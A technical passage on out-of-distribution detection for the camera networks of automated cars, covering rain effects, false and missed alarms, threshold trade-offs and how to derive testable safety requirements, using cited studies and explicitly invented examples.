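Becker and colleagues compared how well many scores separate clean COCO photographs from copies with noise, blur, artificial weather and other damage. The comparison covers most of the methods described above, though the photographs are not road images.

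| Score | AUROC, mildest damage | AUROC, strongest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an object detector | 0.529 | 0.777 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.659 | 0.789 |
| BRISQUE, a standard measure of image quality | 0.747 | 0.825 |
| Classifier trained on damaged images | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| Distance in features trained on damaged images | 0.886 | 0.971 |

BRISQUE uses simple pixel statistics, yet it did better than the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances in the object detector's features. Training on damaged images improved results the most, and even a plain classifier benefited from it. The test damage was not identical to the training damage, but both were artificial.

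Real weather was harder. The table shows how well the best method separated clear from bad weather on two road datasets when trained without and with artificial weather.

| Dataset and condition | AUROC, no weather in training | AUROC, artificial weather in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 0.910 | 0.973 |
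| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 0.513 | 0.810 |

Artificial weather helped every time, including in real rain. Results for the same condition still differed greatly between the two datasets, and Becker and colleagues had made the heavy-weather tests easier by selecting scenes with strong visible effects.

### A good average with one bad condition

At the mildest level of damage, Becker and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.987 for artificial fog but only 0.549 for "spatter", which imitates drops of water or mud on the lens. The mean over all 19 kinds of damage was 0.915. A developer who saw only the mean would think the detector worked well, although it was hardly better than guessing for spatter, one of the most common problems for a car's camera.

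The mean also depends on how many images of each kind the test contains. When all the conditions share the same familiar images, the overall AUROC is the average of the separate values, weighted by the number of unfamiliar images under each condition. The same detector scores 0.943 on fog and spatter together when there are nine foggy images for every spattered one, but 0.768 when there are equal numbers of each.

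A single threshold causes similar trouble. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) studied the confidence threshold above which YOLOv8 reports an object, and the same problem applies to the threshold for an OOD alarm. They looked for the highest threshold at which the network missed no more than 20 per cent of objects on average. The network missed 25 per cent of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all weather, and 28 to 36 per cent at night when the threshold came from clear days.

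Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back to 20 per cent, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false objects per image. The car would also have to detect which condition it was in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators failed to identify fog. Developers should therefore report an OOD detector's missed alarms separately for each condition, at the threshold the car will use.

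### Objects the network never reports

A detector that scores whole images can detect fog but may miss a single object, such as a mattress. Many methods for detecting new objects instead score each box the network reports. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods can't detect an object if the network reports no box for it. Ordinary training treats anything outside the known classes as background, so the network learns to ignore it.

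Their solution is to add a class for unknown objects and train the network to find them. This extends the idea of a reject class from labelling to locating. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual on a street and used an image generator to paint these into real street scenes. The generator sometimes painted another car instead of, for example, a penguin, so a second network checked whether the object had appeared and drew a box around it.

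The table shows the share of unknown objects that each method found on three sets of real images, followed by the number of false boxes. For the ordinary network, any box on an unknown object counts as finding it, whatever the label. VOS is a 2022 method that scores boxes the network has already found.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 25.5%, 144 false | 60.9%, 6,772 false | 28.7%, 3,932 false |
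| VOS | 2.9%, 17 false | 39.8%, 2,359 false | 17.3%, 921 false |
| Trained on painted objects | 85.2%, 471 false | 57.3%, 1,222 false | 64.6%, 2,565 false |

This is a large improvement for small obstacles on the road, and mean average precision on familiar objects fell only from 42.2 to 40.6 per cent. The planner also receives a position to steer around, which an alarm about the whole image would not give it. But half of the boxes on RoadObstacle and two-thirds of those on LostAndFound were false, which is too many if the car brakes for every box. The method did less well on RoadAnomaly, whose web photographs show groups of objects, such as a flock of sheep.

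### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to detect?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar images may be the wrong goal, because a car needs to detect when its perception is wrong. A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly, so even a perfect OOD detector would raise false alarms and miss errors. The line between familiar and unfamiliar images is also vague. When they brightened photographs of animals and vehicles by a factor of two, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent, but it is unclear whether such images should count as unfamiliar.

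The researchers tested the objection by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which is simple in an experiment because they know which images come from the unfamiliar set. They combined 27 unfamiliar datasets with two network designs and measured what share of the networks' errors the perfect detector would catch. The median share was below 93 per cent when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, and lower still for changed conditions and for images manipulated by an attacker.

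A calculation with their accuracy figures shows why, and suggests that the detector would catch a much smaller share of errors on a road. Suppose a test contains 1,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 63 wrong, and 1,000 images of new objects, all of which it gets wrong because it has no label for them. The perfect detector catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94 per cent. If there are only 10 new objects for every 1,000 familiar images, it catches 10 errors out of 73, or 14 per cent.

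Changed conditions also cause false alarms. At three times the normal brightness, the network was still right on 55 per cent of the images. A perfect detector would flag every brightened image as unfamiliar, so more than half of its alarms would be for images the network got right.

Zimmermann and colleagues provide more recent support. They tested how well different scores could identify ordinary COCO photographs in which a person had been missed. Three standard OOD scores had AUROCs of only 0.525 to 0.543, while the researchers' own failure predictor reached 0.929. When the predictor's threshold was set for 5 per cent false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs that the predictor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all photographs.

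Part of this advantage comes from the training labels, since the OOD scores were fitted only to safe photographs. A simpler model given the same labels and both networks' features reached 83.7 per cent, so the cosine similarity adds little. The figure rose to 84.5 per cent because the predictor removed photographs in which YOLOv8 missed people, not because YOLOv8 found more of them. A car's fallback would still have to handle the removed frames. One missed person makes a photograph unsafe, so crowded scenes are probably among the first removed.

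The predictor also performed less well on unfamiliar images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six unfamiliar domains, including cartoons and sketches, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for new domains too, but its own results contradict this. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test the predictor on road data, and running DINO alongside the object detector adds a substantial delay.

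The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an OOD detector has a second purpose. Hodge and colleagues explain that it helps a system notice when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), outside which a safety claim no longer holds. An error rate measured on dry streets doesn't show how often the networks will be wrong on flooded ones. An alarm on a flooded street is therefore reasonable even if the networks happen to be right, because nobody has shown that they usually would be.

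Hodge and colleagues distinguish three sources of error, using the example of a traffic-sign network for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign may be inside the ODD but have too few training images. A third sign may be well represented in the training data, but the network has not learned to recognise it. An OOD detector may catch the first two. The third resembles the training data, so catching the error takes a failure predictor or a correct vote from the other networks.

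Unfamiliarity also predicts errors better across conditions than within one. Becker and colleagues compared 24 kinds of image damage at five strengths each. The easier the damage was to detect, the more it tended to harm object detection, with a rank correlation of 0.85. An OOD score can therefore indicate that the car has entered a difficult condition, even if it can't identify the frames on which the networks will fail. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, accept that developers must still test a monitor against every kind of unfamiliar input that their safety analysis identifies.

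For a car with three networks, developers could train a failure predictor on wrong majority votes instead of one network's misses. The predictor's miss rate would then directly estimate the probability that a wrong vote raises no alarm. But wrong votes are rare, and developers would have no examples from conditions they have never recorded.

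## How can the detector go wrong in rain?

Rain changes a camera image in several ways, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can make two kinds of error on the same wet road. It can flag an image that looks unusual even though every pedestrian is visible, and it can accept an image that looks almost ordinary even though the rain hides a pedestrian.

### What rain does to an image

A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it appears as a streak. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, describe a method for adding realistic rain to simulated driving scenes. In their model, a drop of diameter D that falls at speed V during an exposure of T seconds leaves a streak with

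length = V × T, opacity = D ÷ (V × T).

A raindrop 1 millimetre across falls at about 3.4 metres per second. In an exposure of a hundredth of a second, it leaves a streak 3.4 centimetres long that blocks about 3 per cent of the light from behind it. A shorter exposure makes the streak shorter but more opaque. Sezgin and colleagues note that rain makes pixel brightness vary strongly and adjusting the camera's settings helps in some cases.

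Only nearby drops form visible streaks. At a rainfall of 8.5 millimetres per hour, the model has about 1,190 drops in each cubic metre of air, but a camera can distinguish them only up to about 3 metres away. Farther off, they merge into a haze. For a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the haze matters more than the streaks because it reduces contrast. Suppose the pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 20 and the road behind it 60, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the haze lets through 60 per cent of this light and adds 40 per cent of its own brightness of 150, the coat becomes 72 and the road 96, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 to 24.

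Rain also darkens the scene and makes the road reflective. Headlights leave long bright stripes on the asphalt, and a car's reflection can look like a second car. Spray behind a lorry acts like a small patch of dense fog.

Drops on the lens can be the most serious problem. According to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a single drop can easily incapacitate a camera of any resolution. If the camera is mounted behind the windscreen, the wipers clear the drops but briefly block its view.

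*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a test of how rain on the lens affects pedestrian detection. The researchers filmed in December rain with and without an air jet that kept the lens clear, for 100 seconds each. They counted a detection as successful if the network found the pedestrian in three consecutive frames. The jet raised the detection rate from 8.3 per cent to 41.6 per cent, so the network still failed more often than not.

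### A needless stop and an unseen pedestrian

Suppose it is raining steadily by day, and all three networks report the cyclist 40 metres ahead. The rain streaks and dark sky push the detector's score above its threshold. This is a false alarm, because the networks are handling the image correctly. Under the decision table, the car slows down gently when the vote is three to none and the detector raises an alarm. Because the rain continues, the alarm persists and the fallback starts.

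At Level 3, the car then asks its user to take over in bad weather. At Level 4, it pulls over or stops on a slippery road while the drivers behind it can't see well. Falling back to simpler perception can also increase the danger. If the car switches to radar, which often cannot detect pedestrians, it stops using three working networks and may miss someone crossing the road.

Now suppose light rain is falling at dusk and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the lane. All three networks miss the pedestrian, whose coat barely stands out from the wet road. The rest of the street looks much as it does in the training images, so the detector's score stays below the threshold, resulting in a missed alarm. The networks vote three to none that the lane is empty, and the car drives on normally. If one network had reported the pedestrian, the system would have kept the report as a tentative object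 under the table's rules.

In rain, the networks may detect the pedestrian a little later, and the car also needs more distance to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a dry road, stops within 19 metres. If the wet road allows only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 26 metres. If the networks first report the pedestrian at 20 metres, the car would stop just in time on the dry road but would hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h on the wet one.

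Lowering the networks' own confidence thresholds would recover some of these pedestrians but not all. Taylor and colleagues found that 11 to 18 per cent of the objects in their driving images had no matching box even at a confidence threshold of 0.001. They also point out that a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. A needless stop annoys the passengers and appears in the car's records, but a missed alarm usually appears nowhere unless there is a collision, because the records show three networks agreeing on an image that the detector judged familiar. Developers who rely on such records will therefore hear far more about false alarms than missed alarms.

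### Moving the threshold

An invented example shows how the two errors are connected. A car records 10,000 frames in the rain, and the vote is wrong on 200 of them. The detector raises an alarm on 1,500 frames, including 120 of the 200. The developers then try a stricter threshold, so that a lower unfamiliarity score triggers an alarm. The detector now raises an alarm on 4,000 frames, including 180 of the 200. The table also shows the two extremes.

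| Threshold | Alarms | Wrong votes that pass | Right votes rejected | Share of right votes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm on any frame | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Original | 1,500 | 80 | 1,380 | 14% |
| Stricter | 4,000 | 20 | 3,820 | 39% |
| Alarm on every frame | 10,000 | 0 | 9,800 | 100% |

The stricter threshold cuts unsafe outputs from 0.8 to 0.2 per cent of frames, but the car now rejects 39 per cent of the frames on which its networks are right, up from 14 per cent. The detector does much better than chance. At the looser threshold its 1,500 alarms catch 120 wrong votes, while alarms on 1,500 randomly chosen frames would catch only about 30. But moving the threshold only trades missed wrong votes for rejected right ones, and does not make the detector any better at telling them apart.

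Taylor and colleagues propose choosing which detected objects to keep by asking how many false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one miss. In the example, the stricter threshold stops 60 more wrong outputs but rejects 2,440 more good ones, or about 41 good outputs for each wrong one stopped. A designer who would accept more than 41 false alarms to avoid one miss would choose the stricter threshold. The number is hard to choose in practice because a needless slowdown on an empty street does little harm, but an emergency stop on a wet motorway may kill someone.

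Counting frames can also mislead, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so developers need to count events as well. At 30 frames per second, the 80 wrong outputs that pass at the original threshold could be 80 separate errors, each corrected in the next frame. They could also come from the networks missing one pedestrian for 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 37 metres. Likewise, the 1,380 rejected good frames could be scattered over the whole drive or come from a single 46-second shower.

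Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, measured a similar trade-off on real images, although not specifically in rain. They trained segmentation networks on German streets, tested them on Indian ones and rejected the images that their detector rated least familiar. For one network, the mean intersection over union was 43.6 per cent on all the images, 44.7 per cent on the most familiar three-quarters and 49.4 per cent on the most familiar quarter. Rejecting three images out of four raised the score by less than 6 percentage points, and the network still made many errors on the remaining images.

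### An experiment in which all rain was unfamiliar

The number of false alarms depends on both the threshold and which images developers count as familiar. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Reduced Robust Random Cut Forest for Out-Of-Distribution detection in machine learning models*, built a detector for a learned controller that takes a camera image and outputs how hard to brake. They trained the controller in the CARLA driving simulator without rain and built the detector from 8,197 images of the same dry conditions.

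The detector sorts the training images into 100 trees by splitting them at random values until each image is alone on a branch. A new image that differs greatly from the rest splits off near the root and pushes many other images one level deeper. The detector's score measures this displacement.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits labelled light, medium and heavy rain as out of distribution. They inserted five images of each kind into one stream of dry images, and one of each into another. The detector raised an alarm on every rainy image and on none of the dry ones, and its score tended to rise with the amount of rain.

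That is a perfect result for telling whether an image came from the dry training set, which is all the experiment tested. The test included only 18 rainy images, all from a simulator, and the researchers left real-world data to future work. More importantly, they do not report whether the controller braked badly in the rain, so every alarm there could have been false. They did check the controller's braking in a simpler experiment, where a controller received the distance to an obstacle, the car's speed and the friction of the road instead of images. It had trained at speeds of 40 to 70 miles per hour and crashed when the car started at 75, so the alarms in that experiment coincided with real failures.

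Whether the label suits a car depends on its operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD excludes rain, an alarm in a drizzle is correct because the car has left the conditions covered by its safety case. If the ODD includes rain, a detector built only from dry images would start the fallback in every shower and provide little information beyond what a rain sensor could.

Adding rainy images to the training data of both the networks and the detector removes false alarms in rain but can cause missed alarms. The detector may then stop flagging rain altogether, including rain in which the networks still miss pedestrians. The added images usually improve the networks' performance in rain without making it reliable.

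*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that OOD monitoring relies only on networks' tendency to perform worse on data unlike their training data. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector can flag inputs the network handles correctly and miss inputs it gets wrong.

### How well do detectors recognise real rain?

Keser and colleagues tested detectors on artificial drops on the lens and on real wet streets. Each detector took its features from a large general-purpose vision model, which had not been trained for the car's task, and estimated how probable those features were in the training data. The researchers set the threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar images would raise an alarm. The table shows the share of bad-weather images that raised no alarm.

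| Source of the features | Artificial drops on the lens | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0% | 35% | 4% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 4% | 22% | 3% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 37% | 67% | 38% |

Real rain was the hardest condition for all four detectors. The real rain images show rain's effects on the surroundings but no drops on the lens, and Keser and colleagues suggest that some detectors respond more to changes at the camera than to subtle changes in the scene. This matters because a subtle loss of contrast can be enough to hide a pedestrian. Some detectors can also miss drops on the lens. An energy score calculated from a segmentation network's output failed to flag 99 per cent of the images with artificial drops.

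Keser and colleagues took their real rain and snow images from the ACDC collection and included clear-weather ACDC images among the familiar ones. Their detectors therefore had to recognise the weather itself, not just a different camera or city. This is close to what happens in a car, where the camera stays the same when it begins to rain.

Becker and colleagues tested their detector on heavy rain in three road datasets. When the detector was trained without artificial weather, its AUROC was 0.79 on Seeing Through Fog, 0.65 on BDD100K and 0.64 on DSERT-RoLL. Training with artificial weather raised these figures to 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81, but the detector still scored a clear image as more unfamiliar than a rainy one in 11 to 19 per cent of comparisons.

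Those figures cover only rain with strong visible effects. Becker and colleagues left out light rain and scenes with a wet road but barely visible rain, conditions a car also has to drive in.

A rainy image that raises no alarm is harmless if the vote among several networks is right. None of these experiments counts the rainy images on which that vote was wrong, so none measures how often the detector failed to raise an alarm when one was needed.

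### Results by rainfall intensity

Wang and colleagues came closer to showing when networks fail. They added simulated rain of 1.2, 8.5 and 12 millimetres per hour to reconstructions of real intersections and ran two object detectors, YOLOv10n and YOLO26n. Both detected a nearby light-coloured car with a confidence of about 0.85 at every rain rate. For a darker car farther away at another intersection, both detectors' confidence fell from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4.

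If the voter counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, both networks would keep the near car and lose the far one. If both cars were on the same street, an alarm about the whole image would be needed only for the far one. Confidence was not a dependable warning, because YOLOv10n mistook a nearby truck for a car and its confidence in this wrong answer rose as the rain became heavier.

The researchers also had UniAD, a learned system that plans a path directly from images, drive in the simulation. When another car cut in 10 metres ahead, UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and at 1.2 millimetres of rain per hour, but crashed at 8.5 and 12. It had already come within 0.11 seconds of a collision in clear weather, so even a small effect from the rain may have been enough to cause the crashes. UniAD did not hit a stationary car at any intensity, and it came closest at 8.5 millimetres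 per hour, not 12. Only one run is reported for each condition, so the results do not establish a rainfall rate at which driving becomes unsafe. The simulation also leaves out raindrops on the lens.

Even in physical tests, the rain may not match its labelled intensity. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA, a German test site with an artificial rain system. The mean measured rainfall was 31.2 millimetres per hour at a setting of 50, and 17.4 at a setting of 25. In another facility, the number of laser points returned from a target fell as the rain increased but partly recovered at the heaviest setting, probably because a different nozzle arrangement changed the size and spread of the drops. A detector that passes a test at "50 millimetres per hour" may therefore have faced much lighter rain, or drops unlike those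 on a road.

No road accident has been publicly traced to an OOD detector that failed in rain, and no public study reports a detector's false and missed alarms against measured rainfall on real roads. The nearest evidence comes from American Automobile Association (AAA) tests of cars on sale in 2021, reported by the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International in April 2022. The AAA drove the cars on a closed course with a water jet aimed at the windscreen in front of the camera. The cars struck a stationary vehicle target in 33 per cent of runs at 56 km/h, and lane keeping was ineffective in 69 per cent of runs at 72 km/h. None of the cars warned that its performance had dropped. They had ordinary driver-assistance systems, and the published results do not show whether any of these contained an OOD detector.

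## How does such a failure become a better requirement?

A detector can start the fallback in ordinary rain, or accept an image in which all three networks have missed a pedestrian, and still meet every requirement its developers wrote. The developers then have to correct the requirement as well as the software. To do that, they need to know how each component requirement follows from what the whole car must do.

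### From a safety goal to the training data

Hawkins works through such a derivation in the traffic-sign use case, which the British standards body BSI published to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800. One camera feeds one YOLO-family object detector. The detections and information from the car's other channels go into a database of nearby objects, and a decision component acts on its contents. The design has no voter or out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, but developers could derive requirements for both in the same way.

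Engineers start with requirements for the whole vehicle, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From the number of signs the car will pass in that distance, they calculate the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. They also consider how many frames the decision component needs and the distance the car needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. The requirements then become more technical at each level.

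| Level | Requirements in the use case |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the learned component | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Report a sign where there is none in no more than 1% of frames. Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. |
| Machine learning requirements | Reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Maintain it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. |
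| Data requirements | Use images like those from the car's own camera, with UK signs only, boxes that enclose the whole sign, equal numbers of each sign, and samples of every viable combination of conditions. |

Information can get lost at each level. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames per second. A detector could meet the 95 per cent requirement by missing every sign in about nine of those frames, which is harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 in all 173 frames. The mAP combines missed signs, false signs and misplaced boxes in one number, so developers have to show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three safety requirements.

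The data requirements are also hard to meet in full. The use case has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 cases to cover, although some combinations are not viable. The dataset has about 52,000 images. Hawkins finds too few images with heavy rain and fills the gap with AI-generated ones, and people check a random sample of them.

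Practitioners describe similar difficulties. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people at five companies. Interviewees could often derive a system's required accuracy from its function, but found it much harder to derive requirements for the data and its labels.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers can also derive requirements from failures. They can justify a new requirement by tracing it to a triggering condition or to the cause of a functional insufficiency, so a failure in rain is a sufficient reason to add one. They must tell the team responsible for the wider system if the AI meets its requirements in only part of its input space. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps its mAP of 0.90 only up to a certain level of haze. The developers can respond with more data, a different design or further requirements,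 or they can ask the system team to allow driving only up to a certain level of fog.

### Adding a voter and a detector

The next table applies the same method to three networks, a voter and an OOD detector. An encounter is one approach to one pedestrian. All the numbers are invented and too lenient for a real car.

| Level | Requirement for rain inside the operational design domain (ODD) |
|---|---|
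| Vehicle | The car shall not hit a pedestrian it could have avoided. |
| Perception as a whole | The planner shall receive a trusted output that omits the pedestrian in no more than 1 of 1,000 encounters. |
| Networks and voter | The voted output shall omit the pedestrian in no more than 10 of 1,000 encounters. |
| OOD detector | The detector shall raise an alarm in time in at least 90% of the encounters in which the vote omits the pedestrian. |
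| Data | The training and test sets shall each include pedestrians in every combination of rainfall, light and clothing. |

The limit for perception is the product of the limits for the vote and the detector (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Developers can therefore relax one limit if they tighten the other. If the vote omits the pedestrian in 2 of 1,000 encounters, the detector can miss half of those and perception still meets its limit.

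The requirement has to apply to the vote and not just to each network. Suppose developers allow each network to miss 5 per cent of pedestrians and the vote to miss 1 per cent. If the misses are independent, two or more networks miss the same pedestrian in 0.7 per cent of encounters, which is within the vote's limit. If all three networks share a tenth of their misses, the figure rises to 1.1 per cent, and the vote exceeds its limit even though each network meets its own requirement.

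### Tracing the pedestrian missed at dusk

To trace the missed alarm for the pedestrian in the dark coat, the developers first need a record of the event. It should include the frames before and after, each network's boxes (even those below the confidence threshold), the detector's score, the rainfall, the light level and the software versions. A missed alarm can't trigger a recording, so the car needs other triggers, such as a radar return from a lane that the networks report as empty. Without a full record, the developers may be unable to locate the fault. A practitioner interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues explained that modules can each work as intended and still behave strangely in combination.

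Developers can replay the scene in a simulator and change one thing at a time to find the triggering condition. The results below are invented.

| Replay | Networks that report the pedestrian | Detector's score (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded: light rain, dusk, dark coat | 0 | 3.1 |
| No rain | 2 | 2.2 |
| Daylight | 3 | 3.0 |
| Light-coloured coat | 3 | 3.1 |
| Heavy rain | 0 | 6.4 |

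Removing any one of the rain, the dusk and the dark coat restores a correct majority, so the triggering condition is all three together. The networks failed because of the low contrast between the pedestrian and the road, but the detector's score hardly changes with that contrast, although it rises with the rain.

The cause may lie in the training data. If only 30 of 200,000 training images show a darkly dressed pedestrian in rain at dusk, the networks have had little chance to learn the case. Developers should also check the labels, because a network learns to treat the shape of an unlabelled pedestrian as background. One interviewee said their team selects scenes such as rainy nights for checking, since annotators may label people less accurately in them than in daytime scenes.

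The threshold may also be wrong. Developers can compare the detector's scores on rainy frames where the vote was wrong and rainy frames where the vote was right. If the first group mostly scores 4 and the second 2, a threshold of 3 would separate them. In the replay, both groups score about 3, so no threshold would help.

A third possibility is a vague ODD. If it permits "light rain", the people who collect training images and those who test the car may interpret the term differently. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, replace such words with measurements for an automated valet parking system. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can lead to a hazard, to trace the danger of hitting a pedestrian back to conditions such as rain and poor lighting. They then give each condition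 numerical limits. For example, rain is light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.7 and heavy above that.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the limits automatically by fitting a decision tree to simulation results, but engineers would need to review the resulting rules. At high speed, the rules in their example accept very heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and reject it when visibility is better, which is the reverse of what a safe limit should do. This reading assumes that the units match those in the paper's table of limits.

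### Why "flag unfamiliar inputs" cannot be tested

If the detector's only requirement were "The detector shall flag unfamiliar inputs," neither failure would violate it. In steady daytime rain, the detector started the fallback after flagging an image that did look unusual. At dusk, it did not flag the image, which looked much like the training data.

No test could clearly show a violation of this requirement. Two testers could disagree about whether a street in drizzle is unfamiliar, and the requirement has no criterion for deciding. It sets no minimum share of inputs to flag and no time limit. It also sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm on every frame would pass.

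Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable target instead, such as a false positive rate of X per cent at a true positive rate of Y per cent. This is a clear improvement, but a detector can meet such a target and still miss most wrong votes, as happened in the invented drive of 100,000 frames.

### Four requirements for rain

Four requirements can replace the vague one. The numbers are invented for a Level 4 car whose ODD includes rain of up to 7.7 millimetres per hour.

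| Requirement | Wording |
|---|---|
| False-alarm limit | In rain of up to 6 mm per hour, the detector shall raise an alarm on no more than 2% of the frames on which the vote is right. These alarms shall start the fallback no more than once in 50 hours of driving in such rain. |
| Alarm outside the ODD | When the car enters rain of more than 7.7 mm per hour, the detector shall raise an alarm within 2 seconds in at least 99% of test runs. |
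| Missed-alarm limit | In rain inside the ODD, the detector shall fail to raise an alarm in time in no more than 10% of the encounters in which the vote omits a pedestrian. |
| Fallback | When an alarm has lasted for 10 frames, the car shall begin braking at 2 metres per second squared within half a second and stop at the nearest safe place. It shall brake harder for any object that the radar reports in its path. |

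The false-alarm limit stops at 6 millimetres per hour because neither the detector nor a rain gauge is exact. If the limit applied up to 7.7, the detector would have to accept rain of 7.6 millimetres per hour and reject rain of 7.8. The gap lets the detector raise an alarm slightly early. The limit counts fallbacks as well as frames because false alarms stop the car only when they are consecutive and form a lasting alarm.

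The out-of-distribution detector must raise an alarm outside the ODD even if the networks can still detect every pedestrian. The missed-alarm limit covers failures inside the ODD, such as the one at dusk.

The meaning of "in time" depends on the fallback. At 50 km/h, a car that begins braking after half a second and slows at 2 metres per second squared needs 55 metres to stop. Waiting for 10 frames adds almost 5 metres, so the alarm must begin when the pedestrian is about 60 metres away. If the car braked at 5 metres per second squared, 31 metres would be enough. Gentle braking protects the drivers behind but requires an earlier alarm. A detector that responds to the weather can provide one, because it can raise the alarm before the pedestrian appears.

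Developers need to set the limits together, because a detector could meet the false-alarm limit by never raising an alarm, or the missed-alarm limit by always raising one. Meeting both limits can be hard. In the invented example of 10,000 rainy frames, the original threshold accepted 40 per cent of the wrong votes, and the stricter one rejected 39 per cent of the right ones. If the percentages were the same for encounters, neither threshold would meet both limits, and the developers would need a better detector or better networks.

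In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) derive similar requirements for a different monitor, which checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. The hazard is that the system mistakes an ordinary road near a motorway for the motorway. In their example, the monitor's accuracy may differ by no more than 2 per cent between dry and wet roads, and the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the monitor's confidence falls below 0.80. When tests show more risk than the target allows, developers tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

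Their example also shows why a percentage requirement must define what it counts. The monitor must be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five results per second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours. A monitor could therefore meet the percentage requirement and still make 1,800 false classifications in that time, unless a long run of wrong results counts as a single error.

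### What the detector may accept

The alarm outside the ODD and the missed-alarm limit have a more formal counterpart. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, define what a detector may accept by comparing sets of images. An image is accepted if the detector raises no alarm on it. They require that

accepted images ⊆ images inside the ODD,

accepted images ⊆ images on which the network is certain,

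where ⊆ means "are all among the". If the ODD excludes snow, a single snowy image that raises no alarm violates the ODD condition. If the ODD includes heavy rain at night but the network is uncertain there, the detector must still reject those images. Developers can check the two conditions separately, because the ODD need not contain everything the network is certain about, or the reverse.

Cheng and colleagues add two requirements for the system around the detector. The first is that an output counts as correct when the network is uncertain and the system reports this. The second is that the network's error rate must stay below a set limit when it is certain. They conclude that showing the error rate on accepted images is below the limit may be enough, in which case the detector doesn't need to estimate uncertainty itself. They also argue that well-calibrated confidence, where answers given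 with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time, does not directly support a safety claim.

Certainty is hard to measure because a network can be confident and wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether the network's answer is correct and whether it stays the same under small random changes to the image. A three-network system could apply the same test to the majority vote.

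The containment conditions are clearer than "flag unfamiliar inputs", but they are incomplete. A detector that rejects every image satisfies both conditions because it accepts nothing, so developers also need a limit on false alarms. The conditions also allow no exceptions, a standard that a learned detector is unlikely to meet. Cheng and colleagues propose supporting the conditions with statistical tests, which in practice means accepting a small rate of violations.

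Such tests need images from outside the ODD. Cheng and colleagues suggest first installing the sensors in cars with ordinary driver assistance, which people drive in all kinds of weather. The manufacturer can use the sensors' recordings when it later upgrades the cars to automated driving with a narrower ODD.

Some ODD limits can't be seen in an image. Cheng and colleagues doubt, for example, that a standard detector can tell Munich from other German cities, which it would have to do if the ODD were limited to Munich. A rainfall limit is a milder case, since a street in 7 millimetres of rain per hour may look the same as one in 8. Developers should choose ODD limits that the car can measure, even if that takes a sensor other than the camera.

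### SMIRK: two hazards, two requirements

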